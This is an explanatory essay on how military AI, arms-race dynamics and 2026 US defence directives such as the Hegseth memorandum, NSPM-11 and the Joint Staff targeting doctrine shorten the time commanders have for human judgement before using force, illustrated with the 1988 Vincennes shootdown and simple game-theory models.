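# How defence strategies and military AI competition shorten the time for human judgement

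## What is a decision window, and how can AI shorten or lengthen it?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, propose targets, plan operations and guide weapons. They value it largely for its speed, because the side that acts first often gains an advantage. That speed can reduce the time people have to think before they use force, or restore some of it. Having too little time to think was a problem before AI, and one of its best-documented cases dates from 1988.

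On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when its radar picked up an aircraft climbing out of Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force shared with civilian airlines. The crew took it for an F-14 fighter. It flew towards the ship, and its pilot did not answer radio warnings. Captain William Rogers fired two missiles and destroyed Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with some 290 people aboard. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first radar contact and the decision to fire. Rogers learned of a possible threat about four minutes before that decision, and had less than one minute for the decision itself.

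Those seven minutes were a decision window, the time between the first sign of a threat or target and the last moment at which a response is still useful. Distance and speed largely fixed its length. The airliner was 47 nautical miles away when radar first detected it, and it closed at five to six miles a minute. Rogers had to act before it came much nearer than ten miles, to leave room for further shots and to stay out of range of any missiles it carried. He had permission to fire at twenty miles but held off because the aircraft emitted none of the electronic signals he expected from a fighter.

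The mistake was avoidable despite the short window. The ship's data showed the aircraft climbing throughout, while a petty officer reported it descending, and the officer advising Rogers could have checked by glancing at his console. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history, adds that the captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged the same contact to be an airliner but kept this to himself because he assumed Vincennes had the better radar picture. Cox also describes a mix-up over track numbers. Rogers asked about a number that the computer had since given to a US Navy jet, and he was told that the contact was descending, which was true of the jet.

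### How much of the window is left for people

Deliberation, the human weighing of evidence, alternatives, law and consequences, has to share the window with other work. The relation is a simple subtraction:

**human time = decision window − (sensing + processing + transmission + execution)**

Sensing collects data through radar, cameras or intercepts. Processing turns the data into an identification or a plan, transmission brings the result to whoever decides, and execution carries out the decision. On Vincennes, detecting the aircraft, labelling it and telling the captain took about three minutes, and execution took about 38 seconds from the turn of the firing key to impact. The time left in the window after these steps is an upper limit on deliberation, since people may have other things to do. Rogers spent most of his four minutes on the gunboats and a jammed gun.

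Invented numbers show how AI can change the result.

| Situation | Decision window | Machine and staff work | Time left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 minutes | 6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| AI speeds up the work | 10 minutes | 1 minute | 9 minutes |
| A rival's faster weapons then shorten the window | 3 minutes | 1 minute | 2 minutes |
| The same faster weapons, without AI | 3 minutes | 6 minutes | None: the response comes 3 minutes late |

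People gain time for judgement as long as the window shrinks by less than the work does. AI saves five minutes of work here, so the commander has less time for judgement than at the start only if the window falls below five minutes. As the last two rows show, people can disagree about the same system because they compare it with different situations. With AI, the commander has half the original four minutes for judgement, but that is two minutes more than when facing the new weapons without AI, when the commander could not respond at all.

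Technology can also lengthen the window itself by revealing the first sign of an attack earlier. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the long range of Aegis, the radar and weapon system on Vincennes, normally gives a crew more time to gather data and think. It could not do so close to an enemy airfield, because an aircraft on the runway has not yet shown any sign of attack.

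### Haste that the enemy imposes and haste that a force chooses

An enemy shortens the window by attacking faster, from closer in or with less warning. The defender has no control over how long a missile takes to arrive. A force can also shorten its own window by raising its tempo, the number of military decisions it makes or strikes it carries out in a given time. Suppose an officer had four minutes for each target before AI, and AI increases that to nine. If headquarters responds by sending three targets in the time it used to send one, the officer has only three minutes for each, less than before AI, even though enemy weapons are no faster.

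Militaries do build systems for higher tempo. General Erik Kurilla, who oversaw the 2025 US bombing campaign against Iran, said his command had built a system able to strike over a thousand targets every 24 hours, as Lyngaas reported in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. One officer reviewing that many targets alone would have under a minute and a half for each. But many people share the work, so we can't tell from this capacity figure how long any single review takes.

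The two causes can be hard to separate. Vincennes had left its assigned station and, according to Cox, crossed into Iranian waters against standing orders. Time really was short once the airliner took off, but the crew's earlier choices had helped to cause that. A mobile target that may disappear is another mixed case, because waiting could mean losing the chance to strike, which may or may not lead to deaths. It helps to ask what would have happened if the people concerned had taken longer. The enemy set the pace if the ship might have sunk, while the force set it if the result would have been fewer strikes that day.

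Pre-fielding review is the testing, legal review and certification of a system before forces use it. It takes days, months or years, and shortening it is different from either kind of haste described above. A memorandum from the Department of War, the name the US Department of Defense has used since September 2025, calls for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons generally within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. A faster review does not reduce the time a commander has in battle, but it can affect how far the commander should trust what the system shows. Nine minutes with a system whose faults are unknown may be less useful than four with one whose faults the crew understands.

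### The kill chain and the OODA loop

The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. In War on the Rocks' *The Last Mile of Pentagon Reform Runs Through the Brigade*, a soldier of the US 82nd Airborne Division describes how slow the middle steps can be. Junior paratroopers watched drone video, wrote coordinates in notebooks and passed them on by voice through several command posts. Every handoff added delay, very little of which was deliberation. Automating such copying removes almost no human judgement, but it is difficult. The brigade spent about 3,500 hours on integration and testing and still had only a partly digital chain.

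Large time savings are possible without AI. Keith Alexander, a former director of the US National Security Agency, recalled in MeriTalk's *Former NSA Director* (2026) that intercepted intelligence in Iraq once took 16 hours to reach the people who needed it to locate targets. Operators and engineers redesigned the process together and cut the delay to about a minute. This shortened only the transmission time in the subtraction above.

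US Air Force Colonel John Boyd described combat decisions as a loop with four phases: observe, orient, decide and act (OODA). A commander gathers information, makes sense of it, chooses and acts, then starts again because the action has changed the situation. Most deliberation happens in the orient and decide phases. The kill chain follows one target, whereas both sides run through the OODA loop continuously, and each gains an advantage by completing it faster than the other. A pace that was sufficient last year may be too slow now if the opponent has sped up, which is one reason rival states might give up time for judgement.

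### Software that advises and weapons that select targets

An AI decision-support system analyses data and proposes targets or courses of action, while a person formally decides. It helps commanders to observe and orient by combining intelligence into one picture, and to decide by ranking their options. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision-support software back to the 1970s, when it relied on elaborate decision trees. Developers now use machine learning, training a model on large amounts of data so that it learns patterns nobody wrote down as rules. The model can then recognise a tank in video or sort intercepted calls. Large language models can also draft briefings and reports, and some products let an analyst question the data in plain English.

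The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, is the US military's main AI-assisted targeting platform. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff had previously moved detections by hand across eight or nine systems. During the 2026 war with Iran, Maven ran with Anthropic's language model Claude and helped to generate and prioritise targets, according to War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*.

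A trial at Nellis Air Force Base suggests how much planning time AI could save. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* reports that an AI system produced courses of action in under a minute, and 97 percent of them were viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of theirs were viable. But the vendor had cleaned and standardised the data beforehand, the exercise lasted two weeks, and one operator called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish.

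The trial appeared to free about 18 minutes, but planners had spent those minutes weighing constraints such as fuel and the mix of forces, which is itself a form of deliberation. Counting that work as "processing" overstates the gain in time for human judgement. Annett and Giordano (2026) point to a related effect in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*: AI filters the information that reaches commanders and so shapes which options they see. A commander with nine minutes and three AI-generated options has time to compare them but may never think of a fourth.

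An autonomous weapon system goes further, selecting and attacking targets without further human action once somebody has activated it. Wood and colleagues note that such weapons have existed for decades, and count anti-radar weapons such as the Israeli Harpy among them. Human judgement comes earlier, when designers set the limits and a commander chooses where and when to use the weapon. The system can therefore be designed to leave people no time for judgement during the attack.

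With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action, whereas a human on the loop monitors the system and can intervene. If nobody responds in time, an in-the-loop system does not fire, but an on-the-loop system goes ahead. Having a human on the loop may be the only workable arrangement for a ship facing a salvo of missiles.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomous weapons, is widely misunderstood. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written shortly before the 2023 revision, found that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, also treats the idea that the policy requires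 a human in the loop as a myth. Yet a Pentagon official told CNN in 2026 that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for leaving key terms ambiguous, and these conflicting accounts support that criticism.

### What the law asks of the person deciding

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, sets a minimum for what deliberation has to cover. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Under the principle of precaution, attackers must take all feasible steps to verify the target and to avoid or reduce civilian harm, including calling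 off an attack when new facts require it.

Commanders have these duties whatever technology they use. Software may help with distinction by spotting a vehicle or person that a tired analyst would miss. Proportionality is harder to delegate to software. Lyngaas writes that the technology is not ready to weigh how much civilian harm is acceptable, and cites experts who hold that people should never give it that task. Precaution depends directly on time, because more precautions are feasible in an afternoon than in a minute. A captain facing an incoming missile can fairly argue that no further check was possible, but that argument is weaker for a headquarters that ran short of time because it had scheduled more strikes.

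## Why would rival states give up time for judgement?

A military that gives its officers time to think takes a risk if its rival does not. Several theories, most of them older than military AI, explain how governments that would all prefer more time for judgement can still end up with less.

### The security dilemma and the fear of surprise attack

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. No higher authority protects states from one another, so each builds up power to be safe. Its neighbours cannot be sure that it only means to defend itself, so they build up power too, and the first state ends up no safer. This can happen even if no state wants war. Robert Jervis, who developed the idea in a 1978 article, argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states cannot tell each other's defensive weapons from offensive ones.

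Rival states may give up time for judgement because each fears that the other will act faster. Software that finds targets quickly helps an army to answer an attack but also to launch one, and a rival can't easily tell which use is intended. Suppose one state automates its air defences because incoming missiles leave its crews too little time. A neighbour notices that these forces now react faster than its own commanders can, and automates as well. The first state has then lost its lead, and both have given up some human control. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) quotes Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, asking in 2016 how the United States should respond if rivals left decisions to machines that decided faster, "even if they're bad".

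Making a rival less secure can be useful, since it may deter the rival from attacking. But the rival's reactions can leave both sides worse off. Scharre gives the example of poison gas in the First World War. Germany became interested in gas partly because it feared French work on it, and the use of gas added to the suffering of soldiers on both sides without giving either a significant military advantage.

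Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, described a version of the problem that can arise within a single crisis. He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But the burglar may shoot because he fears that the householder will, and the householder may shoot because he expects the burglar to have that fear. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

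Weapons that favour the first shot make this fear more dangerous. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government expects 6 units of harm from starting a war, 10 from suffering the first blow, and none from peace. It should wait unless it thinks an attack is more than 60 percent likely. If faster weapons raise the harm from suffering the first blow to 30, the threshold falls to 20 percent. Time lets a government find out that no attack is coming, but a government with three minutes has to act on its first guess. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) similarly argues that in a race to build AI far more capable than people, fears of a first strike might make states quick to fire in a crisis even if those fears were unjustified.

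### The review game

A simple game illustrates the pressure to give up time for judgement. Two rival states, A and B, each decide whether to keep human review of strikes or cut it to act faster, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers are invented, higher is better, and A's result comes first.

| | B keeps review | B cuts review |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A cuts review** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

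If both states keep human review, neither has a speed advantage and both avoid many errors. If only one cuts review, it gains the advantage and a payoff of 4, while its slower rival gets 1. If both cut review, neither is faster but the extra errors remain, so each gets 2.

If state B keeps review, state A gets 3 by keeping it and 4 by cutting it. If B cuts review, A gets 1 by keeping it and 2 by cutting it. Each state does better by cutting review whatever the other does, so both cut it and get 2, although both could have had 3 by keeping it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to keep review would not help by itself, because each state would gain by breaking it.

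This result assumes that a state gains by being the only one to cut review. Hasty strikes can hit the state's own troops, drive away its allies or start a fight it did not want. Suppose such errors lower its payoff from 4 to 2.5.

| | B keeps review | B cuts review |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| **A cuts review** | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A does better by keeping review if B keeps it, since 3 is more than 2.5, but A still does better by cutting review if B cuts it. The situation is therefore stable if both states keep review or if both cut it, and which outcome they reach depends on how much they trust each other. With these numbers, A should keep review if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

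*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a similar game for the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every cognitive task. It lowers each state's payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, to reflect the risk of catastrophe. A state that holds back alone gets 0, so racing is still the better choice for each. The temptation to cut review while a rival keeps it disappears only when the payoff from cutting alone falls below the payoff from mutual restraint, and making mutual haste more dangerous changes neither payoff. The paper's case against racing rests partly on the argument that a rival might not race and that a state's own choices affect whether the rival does.

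Which version of the review game is closer to reality depends partly on whom errors harm. Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that militaries want systems that work and want to keep control of them. He cites the Patriot air-defence system in 2003, when false confidence in its identification of friend and foe led to deadly friendly fire. Errors of that kind lower the payoff of the state that makes them. A mistaken strike on foreign civilians lowers the attacking state's payoff only if its leaders care about the victims or expect consequences such as lost support or retaliation.

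Both versions also treat review only as a delay. If AI shortens the other work enough, a state can keep review and still respond in time, so it gains little by cutting review. A state is most tempted to cut review when even a brief check would make its response late.

Trust is difficult because a rival can't easily check how a state uses its software. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares this with a Cold War treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned one Soviet missile but allowed another that looked identical from the outside, and inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. AI has no comparable test that experts on all sides would accept. A weapon that waits for human approval may look exactly like one that does not, and a software update alone might turn one into the other. Scharre points out that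 financial regulators face a similar race among high-speed trading programs. Regulators can force every trader to stop when prices move too fast, but nobody has that authority over states.

### Racing to the Precipice

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a related problem in *Racing to the Precipice*, a paper they first circulated in 2013. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can move faster by taking fewer safety precautions. This race can shorten the time for careful development and testing, rather than the minutes before a strike.

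Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, *e*, measures how much the teams mind losing to each other. With full enmity (*e* = 1), a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

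Suppose two fully hostile teams (an enmity of 1) know each other's capability, and one leads by 0.2. With nothing to lose, the trailing team is willing to cut its safety to zero to win. To stay ahead, the leader can set its safety no higher than 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. If enmity were 0.5, the trailing team would sometimes prefer to let a safer rival win, and the leader could raise its safety to 0.4. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

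More rivals can reduce safety because they tend to shrink the leading team's advantage. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two is one-third with two teams and one-sixth with five. The table gives the average chance of disaster for fully hostile teams in the model.

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability, including its own | 50% | 80% |
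| Every team knows every capability | 67% | 83% |

More information about capabilities also raises the risk. When a team does not know how it compares with its rivals, every cut in safety adds risk but helps the team only if the scores turn out to be close. Once capabilities are public, a trailing team knows that it will lose unless it takes extreme risks, and the leader has to respond. A leader that is far ahead can be more careful than before, but on average this does not make up for the risks that teams take in close races.

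Confidence about the rival helped in the review game because a state can show restraint more safely when it knows its rival will too. Knowing the rival's capability has a different effect, because it lets a state work out how much caution it must give up to win.

The model applies only partly to battlefield speed. It describes a race with a single prize and a finishing line, whereas armed forces meet repeatedly and can change their procedures after each encounter. In the model, cutting safety always improves a team's chance of winning, but a badly tested weapon may fail in battle. A disaster in the model harms everyone equally, while the victims of a mistaken strike may have had no part in the decision. The lesson about close and hostile rivals applies better, particularly to the review of weapons before they are fielded, because a state that expects its opponent to field a similar weapon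 within months has a reason to shorten its tests.

### Delegating out of fear of being slower

Horowitz's 2019 article on autonomous weapons, "When Speed Kills", addresses battlefield speed. GovAI's summary of his talk on the subject, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, describes how such weapons could act faster and leave people with less control over choices on the battlefield. NTI's *Risky Business* reports his view that fighting at machine speed can bring a quicker victory but also a quicker defeat.

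A leader may therefore delegate decisions to avoid losing, even without expecting a quick win. Horowitz's 2026 article applies this to nuclear weapons. Leaders who fear losing a conventional war before they have time for a reasoned decision about nuclear use could be tempted to adopt launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack, before any missile lands. They could also be tempted to authorise lower commanders in advance to fire. AI need not create this pressure alone. Johnson (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, expects it to shorten decision time mainly by reinforcing other advanced weapons.

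Perimeter, a Cold War Soviet system, shows what delegation of this kind might look like. According to most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. It is also unclear whether the system would make leaders act more hastily. Leaders who are sure that retaliation will follow even if they are killed have less reason to launch on an ambiguous warning, so delegating the decision to retaliate might give them more time to judge whether the warning is real.

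This fits Horowitz's broader expectation that nuclear-armed states will take fewer risks with AI the more confident they are in their second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. States that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea or Pakistan, might be more tempted to automate. An autocrat who distrusts his soldiers may also prefer machines, even if they are no faster, because they cannot join a coup.

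Horowitz also gives reasons to doubt that fear will lead to delegation. Leaders like to keep control over escalation, and their war plans already allow for conventional defeat. If AI detects a missile launch sooner, it can "buy back time" for considering a response. He says the evidence is still too limited to show which effect will be stronger, because militaries have only begun to bring modern AI into nuclear systems.

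### Is this an arms race?

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, argue that autonomous weapons spread easily and are "bound to foment an arms race". Scharre rejects the term "arms race" for military AI as a whole. He uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, under which two or more comparable states are in an arms race when competition makes them all increase military spending abnormally fast at the same time. Normal growth was 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeded 10 percent and could reach 20 to 25 percent.

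Bloomberg Government estimated that the US military spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020. That was about 0.7 percent of a defence budget of over $700 billion, so doubling it within a year would have raised total spending by less than 1 percent. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 percent and described an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to the organisation that learns to use the technology.

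AI could raise military spending in ways that its share of the budget doesn't show. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition* (2026) argues that software which finds more targets will push states to buy more missiles and drones. That money would be counted as spending on weapons, not AI. After the 2026 war with Iran, the US Navy asked for a 1,200 percent increase in Tomahawk missile production, although the article acknowledges that there is no evidence that targeting software caused the demand. It also puts world military spending in 2025 at $2.88 trillion, up 41 percent in a decade. That is about 3.5 percent a year, well below Wallace's threshold, but two states in an arms race could be increasing their spending faster than the world average.

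It is also not obvious which state is ahead. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* lists deployed systems, research spending, manufacturing and business adoption as possible measures, and warns that choosing among them carefully can support almost any conclusion. This uncertainty can worsen the security dilemma, because a government that cannot measure its rival's progress may prepare for the worst.

Scharre accepts that there could be an "arms race in speed" in the biological sense, where predator and prey may both evolve to run faster without either gaining an advantage. He distinguishes this acceleration of warfare from the rush to field systems before testing is complete, and considers both dangerous. He also sees pressure in the other direction, since militaries want to trust their weapons and keep control of their own forces. Talk of an arms race could weaken that pressure by encouraging other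 states to take shortcuts.

The dispute matters for policy because limits on military budgets would do little to restrain a competition over speed. A state can speed up its decisions without buying anything, by removing a human check.

### Does speed win wars?

The case for speed is strongest in a single engagement. A wise decision about an incoming missile is no use to a ship if it comes three minutes late. Striking first can also decide a short war. In June 1967 Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground in one morning and won the war within six days. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor and Germany's rapid advance into the Soviet Union in 1941 also succeeded at first, but both countries lost to enemies that outproduced them. These three attacks involved surprise and movement as much as fast decisions, so they are only a rough guide to what faster software would achieve.

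Horowitz considers leadership in technology "less than half the battle". The states that gain most are generally those that work out the strategy and doctrine to use it. His example is the Union generals in the American Civil War, who distrusted breech-loading and repeating rifles and kept most soldiers on slower muzzle-loaders. The slower rifles probably hurt the army's performance, but the Union still won, so faster weapons can be worth having without being enough to decide a war.

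According to the White House, the United States struck 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran. This tempo shows how much force the military could apply, but the Australian Institute of International Affairs article expresses doubt that such operational gains will turn into long-term strategic success. Destroying a command centre may weaken an enemy without making its government accept the attacker's terms.

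Even where speed helps, cutting deliberation may not be the best way to achieve it. Keith Alexander recalled that operators and engineers in Iraq saved hours just by fixing delays in how they passed on intelligence. A state that removes human review before fixing such delays gives up judgement to save time it could have saved elsewhere.

But governments act on the payoffs they expect. If both states in the review game believe that cutting review alone is worth 4, both will cut, even if the true figure is 2.5, at which they could have sustained mutual restraint. Experience may not correct the mistake, because once both have cut review, neither can observe what would have happened if only one had. Horowitz expects such overconfidence to be most common early in a technology's life, when people believe it works better than it does. Lawfare reports that Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary,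 has already asserted that military AI will be a race and that "speed wins".

States have made dangerous choices before because of what they believed about a rival. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) describes how physicists working on the atomic bomb in 1942 worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere and destroy all complex life. They later found the original calculations flawed, but some concern remained until the first test. The United States continued partly because it feared that Germany was building a bomb too. It carried out the test in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

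## What do national defence strategies order?

Pete Hegseth's claim that "speed wins" comes from a six-page AI strategy memorandum that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. In it, Hegseth also ordered an office to measure how fast AI projects move and to report the figures every month. Unlike the slogan, this order is binding, and it gives the people who run the projects a reason to work differently.

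Many defence documents mix orders, doctrine and rhetoric. An order names an official, a task and usually a date. Doctrine describes how forces should fight, and US commanders follow it unless they judge that exceptional circumstances require otherwise. Rhetoric explains why leaders want a change. All three show intent rather than practice, since officials may miss a deadline, meet it only formally, or find that the technology isn't ready.

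### The January 2026 memorandum

Hegseth wants an "AI-first" fighting force. He launched seven "Pace-Setting Projects". Each has one accountable leader, who reports monthly and had six months to arrange a first demonstration with the system's intended users. One project, GenAI.mil, gives the department's three million staff access to commercial AI models. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents (software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The services, commands and agencies each had 30 days to name at least three more projects to run at the same pace.

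Several of the orders could shorten the time for review.

| What Hegseth ordered | Who has to act | When |
|---|---|---|
| Measures of deployment speed and "operational cycle time" for the seven projects | Chief Digital and AI Office | Monthly reports |
| A delivery schedule that lets forces use the newest AI models | Chief Digital and AI Office | Within 30 days of a model's public release |
| A "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements no statute imposes | Under secretary for research and engineering | Monthly |
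| A justification for refusing the AI office's requests for data | Any office that refuses | Within 7 days |
| Contract terms that allow "any lawful use" of AI services | Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment | Within 180 days |

The memorandum does not define "operational cycle time". It might mean the time engineers take to update software, or the time forces take to get from detecting a target to striking it. If it covers strikes, a project leader who adds a human check will worsen the monthly figure. Hegseth ordered no count of errors, so any reduction in errors from the check may not be recorded. He did order measures of "mission impact", which, together with usage figures, will largely determine future funding, but he left officials to decide whether those measures include accuracy.

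Hegseth told the office to agree a schedule with AI companies that makes deployment within 30 days possible, but he did not tell it to deploy every model by then. He also made this a primary criterion for buying models, so a supplier that needs longer is at a disadvantage. Security approval, integration and testing all have to fit into the same month. A reasonable argument for the rule is that newer models may be more robust, and forces that keep an old model also keep its faults. However, operators may have learned where the old model's faults lie, and they have to learn a new set each time it is replaced.

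The board cannot waive statutes, and Congress has required some operational testing of major weapon programmes by law. Much of the other review before fielding is required only by the department's own policies, including Directive 3000.09, which Hegseth did not exempt from the board's waivers. He also told officials to eliminate "blockers to" data sharing, testing, certification and hiring. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counts the testing rules themselves as obstacles, though he could mean only clearing the way for tests to happen sooner. How much testing is removed depends on which requirements the board waives.

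The department's cost-assessment director will review the budget of any military exercise that does not make meaningful use of AI. A commander who wants to practise fighting without AI, perhaps because an enemy may jam the network, would have to defend the expense.

Hegseth also told officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" for the problem of making a system pursue the goals that people intend. Managers use it for agreement between departments, and Hegseth did not define it. Under either meaning, the comparison ought to depend on the system, because a model that misreads a supply request does less damage than one that misidentifies a target. Hegseth's instruction ranks the dangers the same way for both. An official who asks for another month of tests now has to argue against the secretary's stated view, although the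 instruction neither orders anyone to field a particular weapon nor changes the law of war.

The contract terms remove a check from outside the government, because a supplier that accepts "any lawful use" can no longer set its own limits on how the military uses its models. Anthropic wanted such limits. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the company fell out with the Pentagon because it insisted that its technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon can reply that elected leaders and commanders, rather than companies, should decide how the country fights. If so, the law becomes the main external limit, and international humanitarian law sets no minimum time for a review.

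The memorandum contains almost nothing about human judgement, although a classified annex may contain more. The word "human" occurs once, in a quotation about "human flourishing". This omission is only weak evidence that Hegseth wants to remove people from targeting. In June the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting, and Cameron Stanley, who heads the AI office, said it would keep human judgement "at the center of every targeting decision". However, the qualities Hegseth chose to measure in the January memorandum do not include time for deliberation.

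Hegseth justified haste by citing competition, but he named no rival country and gave no figure for a rival's speed. He wrote that the United States must "build on its lead". In the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, a team that is far ahead can be more careful. Hegseth called for haste despite the lead, which makes sense only if he thinks it is small or could vanish quickly.

### The president's memorandum

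Donald Trump extended the push to the intelligence agencies on 5 June 2026, when he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It replaced a Biden administration memorandum, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. Trump ordered agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to make the most advanced models widely available "without delay". But NSPM-11 also contains clauses on assurance and accountability that Hegseth's strategy lacks.

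The assurance clause requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to operate within the law. It calls for "rigorous" testing, evaluation, validation and verification. Trump defined controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to "take corrective action as needed". A human on the loop, who supervises the system and can intervene, could meet that definition, because it does not require a person to approve an action before it happens. It also sets no time limit for the correction. Correcting a system that sorts intelligence reports an hour later may be soon enough, but nobody can correct a missile strike after impact.

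Half of the clause requires agencies to make sure that no company or adversary can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or alter an AI system that troops depend on. This protects commanders from losing a tool during an operation. It also means that a supplier that discovers a serious fault may not be able to withdraw the model without government approval.

Agencies had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to update their procurement so that new models arrive rapidly. The defence secretary and the director of national intelligence had the same deadline to submit standard testing methods for review. A model could therefore reach users under the faster procurement rules while officials were still reviewing the methods for testing it. Agencies can use their existing tests in the meantime, so this risk does not prove that untested models went into service. Trump also ordered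 an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days.

The White House's public summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, calls accountability "a central pillar" of the policy, but the accountability clause is narrower. It forbids agencies to use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and protects the privacy and civil liberties of American citizens. Commanders and agency heads "remain responsible and accountable for ensuring that these obligations are met". Those obligations do not cover a foreign civilian injured in a mistaken strike, although the assurance clause's general requirement for lawful operation still applies to the strike. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that even the protections for Americans amount to "lip service".

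Like most presidential memoranda, NSPM-11 gives nobody outside the government a right to enforce it. If an agency skips the rigorous testing, a person harmed by the system cannot sue under the memorandum. Agencies must, however, end contracts with companies whose conduct is repeatedly inconsistent with the policy, as far as the law permits, and an agency head who grants an exception must report it to the White House within 30 days. In a note to clients, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects agencies to turn the main policies, including assurance, into contract requirements. The testing clause could then bind companies more tightly than it binds the agencies.

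Trump wrote that competitors were deploying military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but offered no evidence. This accusation could be used to argue for keeping human oversight as something that sets the United States apart, and NSPM-11 does promise "rigorous oversight". It could also be used to argue that oversight is a handicap, as in the review game, where a state that keeps review suffers most when its rival has dropped it.

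### The targeting doctrine

The Joint Staff's new targeting doctrine sets out how US forces decide what to fire at, so it covers decisions made much closer to the moment of a strike. The military approved it in April 2026 without announcing it. It is unclassified but not public, so outsiders know its contents from Bloomberg's report. A new chapter is about the future of targeting.

The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates each action. It envisages a move towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", or human on the loop. It adds that in future wars, the speed of fighting and "our adversaries' own advances in AI" may require "completely autonomous systems". Of the US documents, this one most explicitly links a rival's progress to giving up human control. However, the chapter forecasts a possible need and does not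 authorise a weapon, and any commander who wanted such a system would still have to satisfy the department's rules on autonomy.

Other passages in the doctrine, however, say that the military "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas". An appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting warns that automation cannot replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their area, and for following the law of war, whatever tool they use. The doctrine calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

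According to the doctrine, AI will shorten the "sensor to shooter cycle" and "increase the tempo of operations", and it can analyse intelligence at a scale and speed "far exceeding human capacity". If so, the people who are supposed to guard against over-reliance cannot repeat the analysis themselves. They can check a sample, ask for the underlying images or look for signs that something is wrong, but each of these takes time, and the doctrine, as Bloomberg describes it, sets none aside.

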